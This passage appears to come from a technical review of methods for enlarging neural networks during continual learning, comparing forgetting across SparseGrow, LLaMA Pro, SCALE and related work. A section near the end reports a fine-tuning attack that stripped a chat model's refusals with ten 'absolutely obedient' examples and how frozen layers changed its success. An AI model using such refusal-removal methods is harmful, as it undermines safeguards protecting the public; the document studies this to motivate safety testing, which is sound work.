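The timing of the expansion matters more than this formula. SparseGrow expands the network before new data arrive, during the final epochs (passes through the data) on the current dataset. It widens every layer, copies the old weights into their old positions, fills the rest with random values, and continues training with pruning on the same dataset. The new parameters disturb the network's answers at first, but training can correct this because the dataset is still available. By the time the dataset is gone, the new weights have either been fitted to it or pruned to zero.

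After training on a dataset, SparseGrow marks every nonzero weight as preserved. During later training, it multiplies each weight's update by 1 − P, where P is 1 for a preserved weight and 0 for any other. Zhao calls this gradient gating. New data can therefore change only the weights that pruning had set to zero. The thresholds reset to zero for each new dataset so that those weights can be used again.

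Zhao and colleagues start the new weights at random because, they argue, weights set to zero would never learn. That is true only if a new unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, a case OpenAI's surgery avoided. Neither account of SparseGrow compares it with an expansion like OpenAI's, so it is unclear whether the warm-up on old data does better than a start that causes no disturbance.

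### Less forgetting, and less learning

AdaptCL is the fairest comparison for SparseGrow because it is an earlier method by the same group that prunes and freezes weights in much the same way but never grows the network. The table gives average accuracy on all the permuted MNIST domains seen so far.

| Domains learned | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, fixed size | 68.1% | 66.6% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 45.6% |
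| Plain training, widened | 72.3% | 70.4% | 64.3% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| AdaptCL, fixed size | 96.9% | 87.2% | 80.9% | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| SparseGrow | 96.9% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 66.1% | 52.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from pruning and freezing, which AdaptCL already had. Growth lowered SparseGrow's score by about two points after five domains but raised it by about two after seven and after twelve, as one would expect if extra room helps only once the network is nearly full.

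After 12 domains, SparseGrow's accuracy on earlier domains had fallen by an average of 20.7 points (a backward transfer of −0.207), compared with 57.4 points for plain training at fixed size. Some of this improvement arises because SparseGrow learned each domain less well and so had less to forget. The reported figures imply that it averaged between 69% and 78% on a domain just after learning it, while plain training averaged about 98%. SparseGrow still forgot even though every preserved weight was frozen, because newly active weights feed into the same outputs.

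Zhao and colleagues also tested two sequences of more realistic images. FreshStale has 14,683 photographs of six kinds of fruit and vegetable, which the network sorts into fresh and stale. DomainNet has pictures of objects from 345 categories, and the experiment used its photographs, clip art, quick drawings and sketches as four domains. Every method in these tests used layer expansion, so the results don't measure the effects of lateral connections or extra depth. The tables also include no fixed-size network.

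| Method, all with layer expansion | FreshStale accuracy | FreshStale backward transfer | DomainNet accuracy | DomainNet backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.7% | −0.450 | 46.4% | −0.657 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 69.4% | −0.360 | 46.3% | −0.661 |
| Distillation from the old model (LwF) | 64.1% | −0.424 | 43.4% | −0.699 |
| Distillation on generated images (PRE-DFKD) | 70.3% | −0.200 | 44.6% | −0.475 |
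| SparseGrow | 73.7% | −0.273 | 62.4% | −0.283 |

SparseGrow has the best accuracy on both datasets, by a wide margin on DomainNet. But the FreshStale comparison lacks a fixed-size control, which an earlier chapter of the thesis supplies. There Zhao trained the same kind of network, without growing it, on the same six foods. Plain training reached 65.0%, elastic weight consolidation 72.7%, LwF 68.3%, PRE-DFKD 74.9% and AdaptCL 78.2%. Each beats its widened counterpart by 3.3 to 4.6 points, if SparseGrow counts as the widened AdaptCL. Training details may have differed between the chapters, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Still, it suggests that even the gentlest of the three ways of growing lowered accuracy on a sequence of six small tasks, and that SparseGrow did not fully make up the loss.

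The average also obscures a failure on oranges. At the end of the FreshStale sequence, SparseGrow scored 90.5% on gourds and 82.5% on apples but 35.0% on oranges, which is worse than chance. AdaptCL also scored below chance on oranges, at 41.5%. Zhao attributes this to low-resolution images, which led the network to rely on colour and shape, so that what it learned from other foods conflicted with what it had learned about oranges.

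In the hardest test, the network learned four overlapping groups of the ten digits in turn, so the set of possible answers kept changing. After the last group, plain training with layer expansion scored 0% on the first two groups, while SparseGrow scored 27.9% and 8.1%.

### From image classifiers to language models

SparseGrow is hard to apply to a language model trained in the ordinary way, because it depends on pruning from the first dataset onwards so that some weights are zero and free to change later. Almost no weight in an ordinary model is exactly zero, so the rule that preserves every non-zero weight would freeze nearly all of the original model and leave little besides the added parameters to train. In the thesis's discussion of future work, Zhao calls sparse training to reserve space impractical for models that have already been pretrained.

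The ranking of the three ways of growing may not carry over either. According to *SPARKLING* (2026), which studies how to widen language models during training, earlier research had mostly worked out how to add layers, but widening remained notoriously unstable. It could make the loss spike, prevent the model from converging well, or add capacity that went unused. This difference in difficulty is close to the opposite of the order in Zhao's experiments, probably because language model developers had good ways to start a new layer near the identity, whereas Zhao's new layers were random. Avoiding random layers was not always enough, though, since a badly placed copy of a layer severely hurt LOIRE.

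The mechanism does carry over. In any model that uses all its parameters for every input, new parameters whose effects do not cancel out will change old answers. The size of the change depends on the starting values, the amount added and the design of the model. A 39-point loss in a classifier with random new layers does not indicate what a careful expansion would do to a language model. LOIRE's results are a better starting estimate for that.

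These experiments also measured accuracy only on the kinds of images the network had trained on. This is a serious limit because expansion can change the network's answers to other inputs. In the two-weight network, the unit that solved the new example outputs 0 for the old input (1, 1), so a test on the old task shows no change. But if a developer adds that unit before any training on the input (1, 0), the network's answer to (1, 0) changes from 1 to 3. Warming up on the old example would not remove this effect, because there is no error on that example to correct.

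SparseGrow's warm-up has the same limitation. It fits the new weights to the current dataset and leaves their effect on other inputs unconstrained, except where pruning sets them to zero. A warm-up on ordinary web text could therefore restore a language model's perplexity without restoring how it responds to a request for help with a weapon. Nobody has tested whether this happens in SparseGrow, whose classifiers don't respond to requests.

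### Testing before the new data arrives

An expansion therefore needs its own before-and-after test, even if the model has seen no new data. This means running the same tests on the small model, on the enlarged model before it trains on new data, and on the enlarged model after that training. Any difference between the first two results comes from the growth and any warm-up. Later changes come from the further training, though the expansion can still affect how that training goes.

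LOIRE's expansions showed that a proof of function preservation cannot replace these tests. The tests also have to cover more than the warm-up data, because damage is least likely to show there. For a language model, they would include refusals and dangerous capabilities, with separate results for each category.

SparseGrow expands the network during the last epochs on the old data, so a developer who saves a checkpoint only when training on a dataset ends will have no copy of the smaller model to compare with the enlarged one. That comparison requires an extra checkpoint just before the expansion.

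## SCALE and Grow, Don't Overwrite: training only the added parameters

SparseGrow's rule for protecting old weights would freeze almost all of an ordinary language model. Some developers deliberately freeze all of a finished model's weights, add new parameters, and train only those on the new data. This method needs none of the old data and leaves the original weights unchanged. It can still change the model's behavior, and the size of the change depends largely on where the new parameters' outputs go.

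### New layers between frozen ones

*LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach for large language models, in which whole layers are added. Wu and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and inserted a new layer after every fourth one, giving 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. Each new layer was a copy of the one before it, except that the matrices that write its results into the main signal started at zero. The new layers therefore passed their input on unchanged at first, so the enlarged model started with the same outputs as the original. Wu and colleagues then froze the 32 old layers and trained the eight new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics.

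The new model solved 28.7% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, up from 13.1%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, rose from 46.9% to 47.9%. Code Llama, which Meta made by training all the weights of the same original model on 500 billion tokens, did better on HumanEval (33.5%) but dropped to 31.1% on MMLU.

The result was worse for legal text. With eight new layers trained on it, the model scored 41.7% on MMLU, five points below the original and barely above the 41.1% it scored after full fine-tuning. No original weight had changed, so the new layers caused the whole drop. The average over five general tests fell by only about 1.6 points, and Wu and colleagues write that all their expanded models effectively preserve general abilities. The position of the new layers also matters. When the eight layers went at the bottom of the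 model, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, fell from 78.6% to 26.1%, about what guessing would yield.

Wu and colleagues also compared the code-and-mathematics model with the original model, token by token, on general questions. They classed 92.6% of tokens as unshifted, 6.8% as marginally shifted and 0.7% as shifted. A 200-token answer would therefore have about 14 marginal shifts and one or two clear ones. The average change is small, but one different token near the start of an answer can alter everything after it.

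### How behaviour changes around a frozen weight

For example, suppose a developer copies a unit with output a and splits its outgoing weight of 0.6 evenly between the two, as in Net2Net, so the next layer still receives 0.3a + 0.3a = 0.6a. The developer then freezes the original and trains the copy. If training raises the copy's outgoing weight to 0.5, the next layer receives 0.3a + 0.5a = 0.8a, a third more than before, even though the original unit's weights haven't changed since the split.

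The change affects any input that activates the unit, including inputs unrelated to the new data. It can also be abrupt. If a unit in the next layer switches on only when its input exceeds 0.7, then for a = 1 it was inactive before training and is active afterwards.

To undo the damage, the developer would have to delete the trained copy and double the frozen outgoing weight, because deletion alone leaves 0.3a instead of 0.6a. In *LLaMA Pro*, skipping the added layers is enough to restore the original model exactly.

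Freezing preserves an old layer's output for a given input, but the layer's inputs may change. In *LLaMA Pro*, every frozen layer above an inserted one receives input that the inserted layer has altered. Preserving the old computation therefore requires restricting how new layers connect to old ones as well as freezing the old weights.

### SCALE's block matrix

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, propose such a rule. They work at Samsung SDS, and their method widens the layers instead of adding new ones. Let X be the vector that the original model passes into a layer, and let X<sup>up</sup> hold the extra entries of the widened vector. Every weight matrix W becomes a block matrix:

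$$\begin{pmatrix} W & W^{12} \\ W^{21} & W^{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's output then has an old part, Y, and a new part, Y<sup>up</sup>:

$$Y = WX + W^{12}X^{up}, \qquad Y^{up} = W^{21}X + W^{22}X^{up}.$$

W holds the original weights, which stay frozen. W<sup>21</sup> carries signals from the old entries to the new ones, W<sup>22</sup> among the new entries, and W<sup>12</sup> from the new entries back to the old. The old stream is the old part of the signal, with X as input and Y as output. If W<sup>12</sup> is zero, Y is WX, as in the original model.

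The same holds for every layer of the network. The original part of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, is also frozen, so the first layer receives the same X as before. Its old output depends only on X and the frozen W, so the second layer also receives its usual input, and so on to the top. Training can change W<sup>21</sup> and W<sup>22</sup> freely because the old outputs don't depend on them. For example, if W = 2, X = 1 and X<sup>up</sup> = 5, the old entry of the output is 2, and it would be 2 for any other X<sup>up</sup>. If training moved W<sup>12</sup> from 0 to 0.1, the old entry would be 2.5.

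OpenAI's surgery also started with zeros in this position, but training could change them from the first update. Lee and colleagues freeze the zeros, so the old stream stays the same throughout training. This resembles a progressive network with a thin second column that receives the first column's activations but doesn't change them.

Lee and colleagues' proof covers a simplified network with residual connections but no attention, feed-forward layers or normalisation. Omitting normalisation could matter because Llama models normalise each vector by its overall size, so growing values in the new entries would shrink the old ones unless the model normalises the two parts separately. Their measurements are therefore useful evidence alongside the proof. While training a widened Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Korean text, they compared the old part of the last layer's output with its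 value at step 0. Its direction did not change at any point. In a model deepened by the *LLaMA Pro* method, the direction changed abruptly around step 1,000 and barely recovered.

The new entries learn better if they start from something useful. Lee and colleagues tried several starting values for W<sup>21</sup> and W<sup>22</sup>. All of them preserved the old stream equally well, as the argument implies, but the model learned best when W<sup>22</sup> started at zero and W<sup>21</sup> started as a compressed version of W.

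### Where the output can still change

At the top of the network, the old and new streams meet. A language model ends by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turning the scores into probabilities. In the widened model, the total score is

$$Z^{UP} = W_{out}X_L + W_{out}^{up}X_L^{up} = Z + Z^{up},$$

where X<sub>L</sub> is the old stream after the last layer and X<sub>L</sub><sup>up</sup> the new one. Z never changes, but training shapes Z<sup>up</sup>. Suppose the old stream scores two candidate tokens at 2.0 and 1.0, so the model picks the first. If the new stream adds −0.5 and 1.5, the totals are 1.5 and 2.5, and the model picks the second. Progressive networks avoid this by giving each column its own output layer, at the price of needing a task label. SCALE needs no label, and so the new stream has a say in every answer.

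This variant, SCALE-Preserve, freezes W<sup>12</sup> at zero in every layer. Its drawback is that the old layers cannot use anything the new entries learn. SCALE-Adapt also starts W<sup>12</sup> at zero but trains it, which gives up the guarantee. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the guarantee in the bottom three of 16 layers.

They derive a bound on how far the final output can move when the lowest L<sub>fp</sub> of L layers keep W<sup>12</sup> at zero:

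$$\|\tilde X_L - X_L\| \le \epsilon\,(L-L_{fp})\,(1+\delta_{fp})^{L_{fp}}\,(1+\delta_{np})^{L-L_{fp}-1}\,\|X_0\|.$$

Here ε limits the size of the weight updates, and δ<sub>fp</sub> and δ<sub>np</sub> limit the size of the weights in the preserving layers and the free layers, with δ<sub>fp</sub> the smaller. With 16 layers, δ<sub>fp</sub> = 0.05 and δ<sub>np</sub> = 0.10, preserving the bottom eight layers cuts the bound to about a third of what it is when no layers are preserved.

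The formula is a rough guide at best. Its derivation assumes that training doesn't change the preserving layers, but W<sup>21</sup> and W<sup>22</sup> do change there, and those changes can enter the old stream through W<sup>12</sup> in higher layers. The measurements agree with the formula's general direction, since English perplexity rose faster and faster as fewer layers kept their zeros. They also suggest opening the connection in the attention layers, where training W<sup>12</sup> raised English perplexity only slightly above the original model's 10.4. Training it in the feed-forward layers raised perplexity much more.

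SCALE-Route tries to combine the two variants. For each token, it computes the old stream's scores twice, once with W<sup>12</sup> set to zero (Z<sub>preserve</sub>) and once with the trained W<sup>12</sup> (Z<sub>adapt</sub>), and compares them by cosine similarity:

$$Z_{route}^{UP} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(Z_{preserve}+Z_{adapt}) + Z_{preserve}^{up} & \text{if } \cos(Z_{preserve}, Z_{adapt}) > \tau \\ Z_{adapt}^{UP} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

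When the two agree closely enough to pass the threshold τ, the model gives an answer near the preserved one, though half of it comes from the adapted scores. When they disagree, it gives the adapted answer. This is a reasonable way to help new material through, but it also sends an old question to the disturbed path when training has strongly disturbed the old stream on that question, which is the opposite of what a safety tester would want. Lee and colleagues offer a proof that routing converges better than ordinary continual learning, but it assumes a convex loss, which transformers do not have, and a router that already sorts the data well.

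### Sudden forgetting on invented biographies

Lee and colleagues tested SCALE-Route on invented biographies from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A model of 160 million parameters first read about roughly 100,000 people, then learned the old task, which was to answer questions about 50,000 of them. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never read about. The score was the share of answers whose first token was correct.

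With full fine-tuning, accuracy on the old task fell to about 15% within 200 steps. A model deepened from 12 to 16 layers by the *LLaMA Pro* method fell just as far and as fast, even though all its original layers were frozen. SCALE-Route, with W<sup>12</sup> trained only in the last layer, stayed at 100% for the first 4,000 steps, then declined smoothly to a final 36.9%.

The deepened model still has its old knowledge but can no longer access it, since skipping the four new layers would restore its full accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had found the same loss of access in ordinary fine-tuning, where old-task accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps. They took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to almost 100% for early checkpoints and to 96% for the checkpoint at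 the end of the new task.

Palit and colleagues attribute such collapses to an early push that moves all representations in the same direction, and their explanation may also apply to growth. An inserted layer could cause such a push by adding the same vector to every input, without changing any old weights. This is a conjecture, because their networks did not grow.

SCALE-Route did much better than the other two methods but still lost 63 points on the old task, even though the unchanged old stream was still running inside the model. That stream alone would have kept answering the old questions correctly, so the loss came entirely from how the model combined it with what it had learned since. The 4,000 steps at 100% don't show that the scores were stable, because first-token accuracy falls only when a wrong token overtakes the right one, and the scores can drift for a long time before that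 happens.

Freezing can reduce forgetting even without growth. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned the new task with its bottom seven layers frozen kept 44.2% accuracy on the old one, compared with 11.2% for plain fine-tuning. Replaying a fifth of the old data kept 76.9%. These figures are not strictly comparable with SCALE-Route's 36.9%, because the old task covered twice as many people. Lee and colleagues tested neither replay nor freezing without growth on the biographies, so their result does not show that the extra width was needed.

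### Korean pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model

In their larger experiment, Lee and colleagues continued pre-training Llama-3.2-1B on Korean web text. They left out English text because it would have acted as replay. They gave the deepened model and LoRA about as many trainable parameters as SCALE. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that the model adds to each weight matrix. The model labelled "bottom layers frozen" has its lowest three layers fixed and no added parameters.

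The English average covers five benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande, and the Korean average covers three. In WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence.

| Score after Korean training (%) | MMLU | WinoGrande | English average | Korean average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.76 | 60.93 | 47.14 | 51.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.01 | 59.12 | 42.79 | 57.21 |
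| LoRA | 25.76 | 58.17 | 42.59 | 57.25 |
| Bottom layers frozen | 26.43 | 59.27 | 42.44 | 54.67 |
| LLaMA Pro | 34.42 | 57.30 | 44.55 | 55.81 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 33.79 | 59.51 | 46.09 | 53.14 |
| SCALE-Adapt | 35.22 | 60.62 | 46.15 | 55.09 |
| SCALE-Route | 36.31 | 61.09 | 46.49 | 55.50 |

Full fine-tuning gained 6.06 points in Korean and lost 4.35 in English. SCALE-Route gained 4.35 in Korean and lost 0.65 in English, so it kept about 72% of the Korean gain with about 15% of the English loss. That is a good trade-off for a developer who cares about English, but full fine-tuning is still better for one who cares only about Korean.

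LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only added parameters, yet it lost as much English ability as full fine-tuning. Its corrections change the result of each matrix multiplication at every layer, so the original weights never act alone. This loss is the experiment's clearest evidence that freezing the original weights does not by itself preserve a model's behaviour.

SCALE-Preserve's old stream gave the same signals as before, but its MMLU score still fell by three points because the new stream added its own scores at the output. SCALE-Preserve also learned the least Korean. Its English average was 0.06 and 0.40 points below those of the two variants with weaker guarantees, but these differences are too small to rank the three on English.

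The deepened model collapsed on the biographies but not during Korean training. Its English average fell by 2.6 points, less than with full fine-tuning, and it learned slightly more Korean than any SCALE variant. Depth expansion on a frozen base therefore causes sudden forgetting in some settings and modest forgetting in others. The representation measurement still showed a sharp turn in the deepened model around step 1,000, and Lee and colleagues report that its English perplexity rose more than SCALE's early in training.

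The comparison depends on learning rates. Lee and colleagues tuned each method's rate so that all of them would learn Korean about equally well, which gave 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0002 for LLaMA Pro and 0.001 for SCALE. Korean perplexity was almost the same for every method except SCALE-Preserve, but average scores on the Korean benchmarks varied more, from 53.14 to 57.25.

### Doubling the feed-forward layers

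Adila and colleagues take a different route in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*. They enlarge only the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, where one matrix, the up-projection W<sup>(1)</sup>, maps the signal to a wider set of hidden units, and another, the down-projection W<sup>(2)</sup>, maps the result back. They duplicate the first matrix and halve the second:

$$\hat W^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} & W^{(1)} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 W^{(2)} \\ \tfrac12 W^{(2)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

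This applies Net2Net's copying rule to every hidden unit at once, so the enlarged model starts with the same outputs as the original. Adila and colleagues chose copies because methods that add zeros require the new parameters to be trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues reached a similar view when they filled W<sup>21</sup> with a compressed copy of the old weights.

In the main variant, G-Freeze, only the new copies train. They write into the same vector that every later layer reads, so nothing stops what they learn from changing the frozen half's inputs. In SCALE's terms, it is as if W<sup>12</sup> were free to train. The unit that went from 0.6a to 0.8a is an example.

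G-Train, the variant for harder tasks, trains the whole up-projection, old and new, and freezes the whole down-projection. Adila and colleagues chose this because earlier research suggests that models store facts in the down-projection. But G-Train seems to have Net2Net's problem of identical copies, because both halves of the up-projection start the same and feed identical frozen weights. The halves would then stay identical throughout training, and G-Train would amount to training the up-projections of the original, unenlarged model. Dropout or another source of randomness could separate the copies. Without one, G-Train's gains would come from the choice of what to freeze, not from growth.

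### Gemma3-1B and the cost of fewer layers

Adila and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, on four tasks: English–French translation, scientific entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another), science questions and mathematical reasoning. They measured retention by accuracy on WinoGrande. They trained every version for as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning needed to converge.

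With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned each new task, but its WinoGrande accuracy fell almost to zero after training on translation or entailment. G-Freeze kept WinoGrande accuracy nearly constant and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every new task except mathematics, where G-Train did better than G-Freeze. The pattern was the same on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

Enlarging every layer adds about 60% to the parameters, and only these added parameters are trained. Adila and colleagues found that enlarging only nine or ten layers gave the same results on the new tasks while adding about 30%. To choose the layers, however, they first fine-tuned the whole model in the ordinary way and picked the layers whose weights changed most. A developer who follows this method therefore has to do a full fine-tuning run before the smaller one. The enlarged model also takes more compute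 to run, since it has about 1.3 to 1.6 times as many parameters as the original.

The number of grown layers mattered most on mathematics, where performance kept improving as more layers grew. On entailment, growing more layers sped up early learning but made little difference afterward. In ordinary fine-tuning, the large weight changes were in a few layers for entailment and translation, but in nearly all layers for mathematics. With G-Train, growing more layers also gradually lowered performance on WinoGrande, as one would expect if each grown layer frees more of the original weights to change.

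### How far "eliminated" goes

Adila and colleagues state that their method completely eliminates catastrophic forgetting. They define the goal as no increase in the model's error on its pre-training text. Because the full pre-training corpus is often unavailable, they use a single benchmark, WinoGrande, as a substitute.

In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, full fine-tuning lowered WinoGrande accuracy only from 60.9% to 59.1%, but it cut MMLU accuracy from 36.8% to 26.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. WinoGrande alone would have suggested that the model was nearly intact. In Adila and colleagues' tests, G-Freeze's WinoGrande accuracy stayed within ±2% as they enlarged more layers, so a similar loss on other tasks could have gone unnoticed. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that G-Freeze forgot anything, but the evidence is too narrow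 to say that forgetting was "eliminated".

The baseline's collapse is also hard to interpret. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, perhaps because it had learned to reply in French or with an entailment label. If so, the model would have lost access to its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, as in the loss that Zheng and colleagues reversed with brief retraining.

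The learning rate probably exaggerated the contrast. Adila and colleagues used 0.001 for every model. Lee and colleagues used the same rate for SCALE but trained the full model of similar size at a rate 100 times lower. The two projects used different training schedules, so these rates are only a rough guide, but a lower rate might well have reduced the fine-tuned baseline's collapse.

As a second kind of evidence, Adila and colleagues compared summed attention-head activity inside the model before and after training. To find the heads that mattered most for a task, they shuffled the answers in its examples, restored the normal activity of one head at a time and recorded how much this helped the model. They then summed the activity of the ten most helpful heads into a vector. On entailment, the vector after G-Freeze had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, compared with 0.28 after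 ordinary fine-tuning. On translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58.

A similarity of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, which is a sizeable change. Only five of the ten most important heads were the same as before on either task. So the enlarged model works more like the original than the fine-tuned one does, but it does not fully preserve the original representation.

An ablation in the same paper gives reason to doubt that freezing the base model prevents forgetting in general. When Adila and colleagues added zero-initialised layers to a frozen model and trained only those, accuracy on the original task fell sharply as the number of layers grew. They present this as an argument for copying. The result also agrees with the deepened model's losses on the biographies, and it means that G-Freeze's success on WinoGrande is evidence only for its way of initialising the new weights.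 It remains unexplained why copying leads to so much less forgetting than zero initialisation, since both kinds of new weights can write into the main signal.

Better tests would vary the inputs as well as the subject. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on small language models that an autonomous research system trained on at most ten million words. In its controlled tasks, a model could recover its score on familiar items and still be unable to apply the same computation to new names. A benchmark that the model has effectively memorised would not show that difference.

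### Refusals under a frozen base

Neither SCALE nor *Grow, Don't Overwrite* measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model of fixed size, on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. The model had resisted every harmful request in their test before this training, and it resisted none afterwards. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought its resistance back to about 99%. As with the biographies, the model had kept the ability but stopped using it.

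They then repeated the attack with part of the model frozen. It succeeded on 99.8% of the harmful requests with nothing frozen, 79.6% with the bottom three layers frozen, and 1.2% with the bottom six frozen. Zheng and colleagues stress that this is not a defence, and an attacker who controls the training could leave the layers unfrozen. The results do suggest that the lower layers matter a great deal for refusals.

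If the same holds for enlarged models, the three methods should differ. LLaMA Pro places its first trainable layer after the fourth, while G-Freeze puts trainable copies in every layer it enlarges, including the lowest. SCALE keeps W<sup>12</sup> at zero near the bottom, so the old signal there is unchanged. No one has run this comparison, and a model could keep refusing one kind of harmful request but not another. The frozen base makes the test easier to interpret. All three enlarged models start with the same outputs as the original, so growth-induced forgetting should be close to zero, and any refusal lost after training must be due to what the new parameters learned. Switching those parameters off, or rescaling the old weights for G-Freeze, should bring the refusal back.

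## When to expand: fixed, growing and self-expanding networks compared

In the cases so far, a person nearly always decided when the model should grow. OpenAI's engineers chose when to double the LSTM, and Han and colleagues scheduled one expansion per domain. The exception was DEN, which grew when its loss stayed above a threshold. Several later systems also use a rule to decide. Such a rule is only useful if growing a model works better than starting with a large one, which is far from settled.

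### Growing against starting large

Caccia, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Anytime Learning at Macroscale*, studied data that arrives in large batches, much as a new snapshot of the web might arrive every few months. All their batches come from the same source, so old and new data never conflict. They wanted a model that works well at every point in the stream, so they added up its error after each batch. If e<sub>t</sub> is the error rate on a fixed test set after batch t, the cumulative error rate over B batches is

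$$CER = \sum_{t=1}^{B} e_t.$$

A model with errors of 40%, 20% and 10% after three successive batches scores 0.7, the sum of its errors. A model that waits for all three batches before training might guess among ten classes until then, giving errors of 90%, 90% and 5%. Its score of 1.85 is worse, although its final error is lower. Caccia and colleagues also added up the compute each model uses on each batch.

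The comparison covered fixed models and three growing ones. The fixed models include single networks and ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately. The growing ensemble adds a network for each new batch and freezes the earlier ones. The growing mixture of experts copies the expert with the largest share of the loss, so that the two copies can divide its inputs. Firefly, a method from 2020, adds units and layers where it estimates that they will reduce the loss most.

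The first experiment split CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, into 100 batches. For the same total compute or memory, a single fixed network almost always performed better than the growing mixture and Firefly. A model that started small and finished large typically did worse than a fixed one of average size. The growing ensemble needed less training compute than the fixed ensemble but more memory.

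They then trained language models on four batches of about 440 million words each. The table gives the perplexity of the larger models after each batch. The last two columns give the compute for training and for running the final model, relative to a single network. Experts add no compute, because each token uses only one expert per layer.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Training | Running |
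|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 experts | 210 | 22.47 | 21.62 | 20.84 | 20.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, 8 experts | 323 | 21.52 | 20.38 | 19.64 | 19.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, 12 experts | 436 | 21.63 | 20.26 | 19.44 | 18.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Grown from 4 to 12 experts | 210 to 436 | 22.47 | 21.22 | 20.39 | 20.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed ensemble of 2 | 420 | 20.32 | 19.55 | 19.14 | 18.92 | 2 | 2 |
| Ensemble grown from 1 to 4 | 210 to 840 | 22.47 | 20.25 | 19.49 | 19.18 | 1 | 4 |

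The grown mixture ended with 12 experts and a perplexity of 20.15, closer to that of the fixed model with 4 experts than to that of the one with 12. The fixed model with 8 experts, about the grown mixture's average size, beat the grown mixture after every batch. The growing ensemble did better than the grown mixture, but the fixed model with 12 experts reached a slightly lower perplexity than the ensemble with the same training compute, and took a quarter of the compute to run.

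Caccia and colleagues concluded that a developer should start with the largest architecture that fits in memory and keep it fixed. Part of the fixed model's advantage may come from how they grew the mixture. For the language models they used a simplified procedure, which they describe as slightly worse than their procedure for images. They also knew the final size in advance. They point out that developers who train the largest model they can afford often find a few months later that they can afford a larger one. A study of this kind can't show whether those developers should enlarge the old model or start again.

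The LOIRE experiments also support starting large, since the fixed-size large model with replay was ahead of LOIRE until the last stage. But growing a network sometimes gives better results. *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues, 2025) compares small image classifiers that were widened by 30% seven times, each time after training stopped improving, with networks trained at the final size from scratch. With one hidden layer, the grown network reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the fixed one reached 53.9%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the grown network reached 84.8% and the fixed one 85.8%. All the data were available throughout, so these results concern training on a fixed dataset.

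Chatzis and colleagues also found that new units often contribute nothing. They expanded a trained layer from 60 to 120 units on images of handwritten digits, giving the new units random weights. Within five passes through the data, 93% of the new units output zero for every image. Firefly left 83% inactive, and their own method, in which new units temporarily use part of the old units' weights, left none. The number of parameters added to a model is therefore a poor guide to how much more it can do.

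Starting with a large model can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. In *AdaXpert*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on a growing share of a 100-class dataset. With a tenth of the data, ResNet-50 reached 38.9% accuracy, while the much smaller ResNet-18 reached 52.7%. With all the data, ResNet-50 was slightly ahead, at 80.3% to 79.3%. The AdaXpert method, which changes the architecture as data arrive, went from 54.6% to 80.7%. A fixed network of moderate size, a widened MobileNetV2, did about as well, going from 54.4% to 80.8%, but it needed 560 million multiply-add operations per image, compared with 149 million at the start and 252 million at the end for AdaXpert's network.

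Growing the model therefore saved compute in these tests but didn't make it more accurate than a well-chosen fixed model. The saving matters most to a developer who runs the model often or can't predict how much data will arrive.

### A trigger based on loss

A rule that expands the network for every new batch is simple but wasteful if the network still has room. Gambella and Roveri (2025), in *SEAL*, expand only when the loss has not improved enough. Let W<sub>t−1</sub> be the model's weights before it trains on the new data D<sub>t</sub>, and let L<sub>t−1</sub> be the loss from the previous batch. The model expands if

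$$1 - \frac{L(W_{t-1}, D_t)}{L_{t-1}} < \tau.$$

The left side is the fraction by which the loss has fallen. The threshold τ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.13 for the other two datasets. Suppose the previous loss was 0.50 and τ is 0.2.

| Loss on the new batch | 1 − new loss / previous loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.4 | Keep the size |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | Expand |
| 0.60 | −0.2 | Expand |

The model keeps its size only if its loss on unseen data is 0.40 or lower. DEN uses an absolute loss threshold, which doesn't suit easy and hard tasks equally well, while SEAL uses a relative threshold that adjusts to the difficulty of the data.

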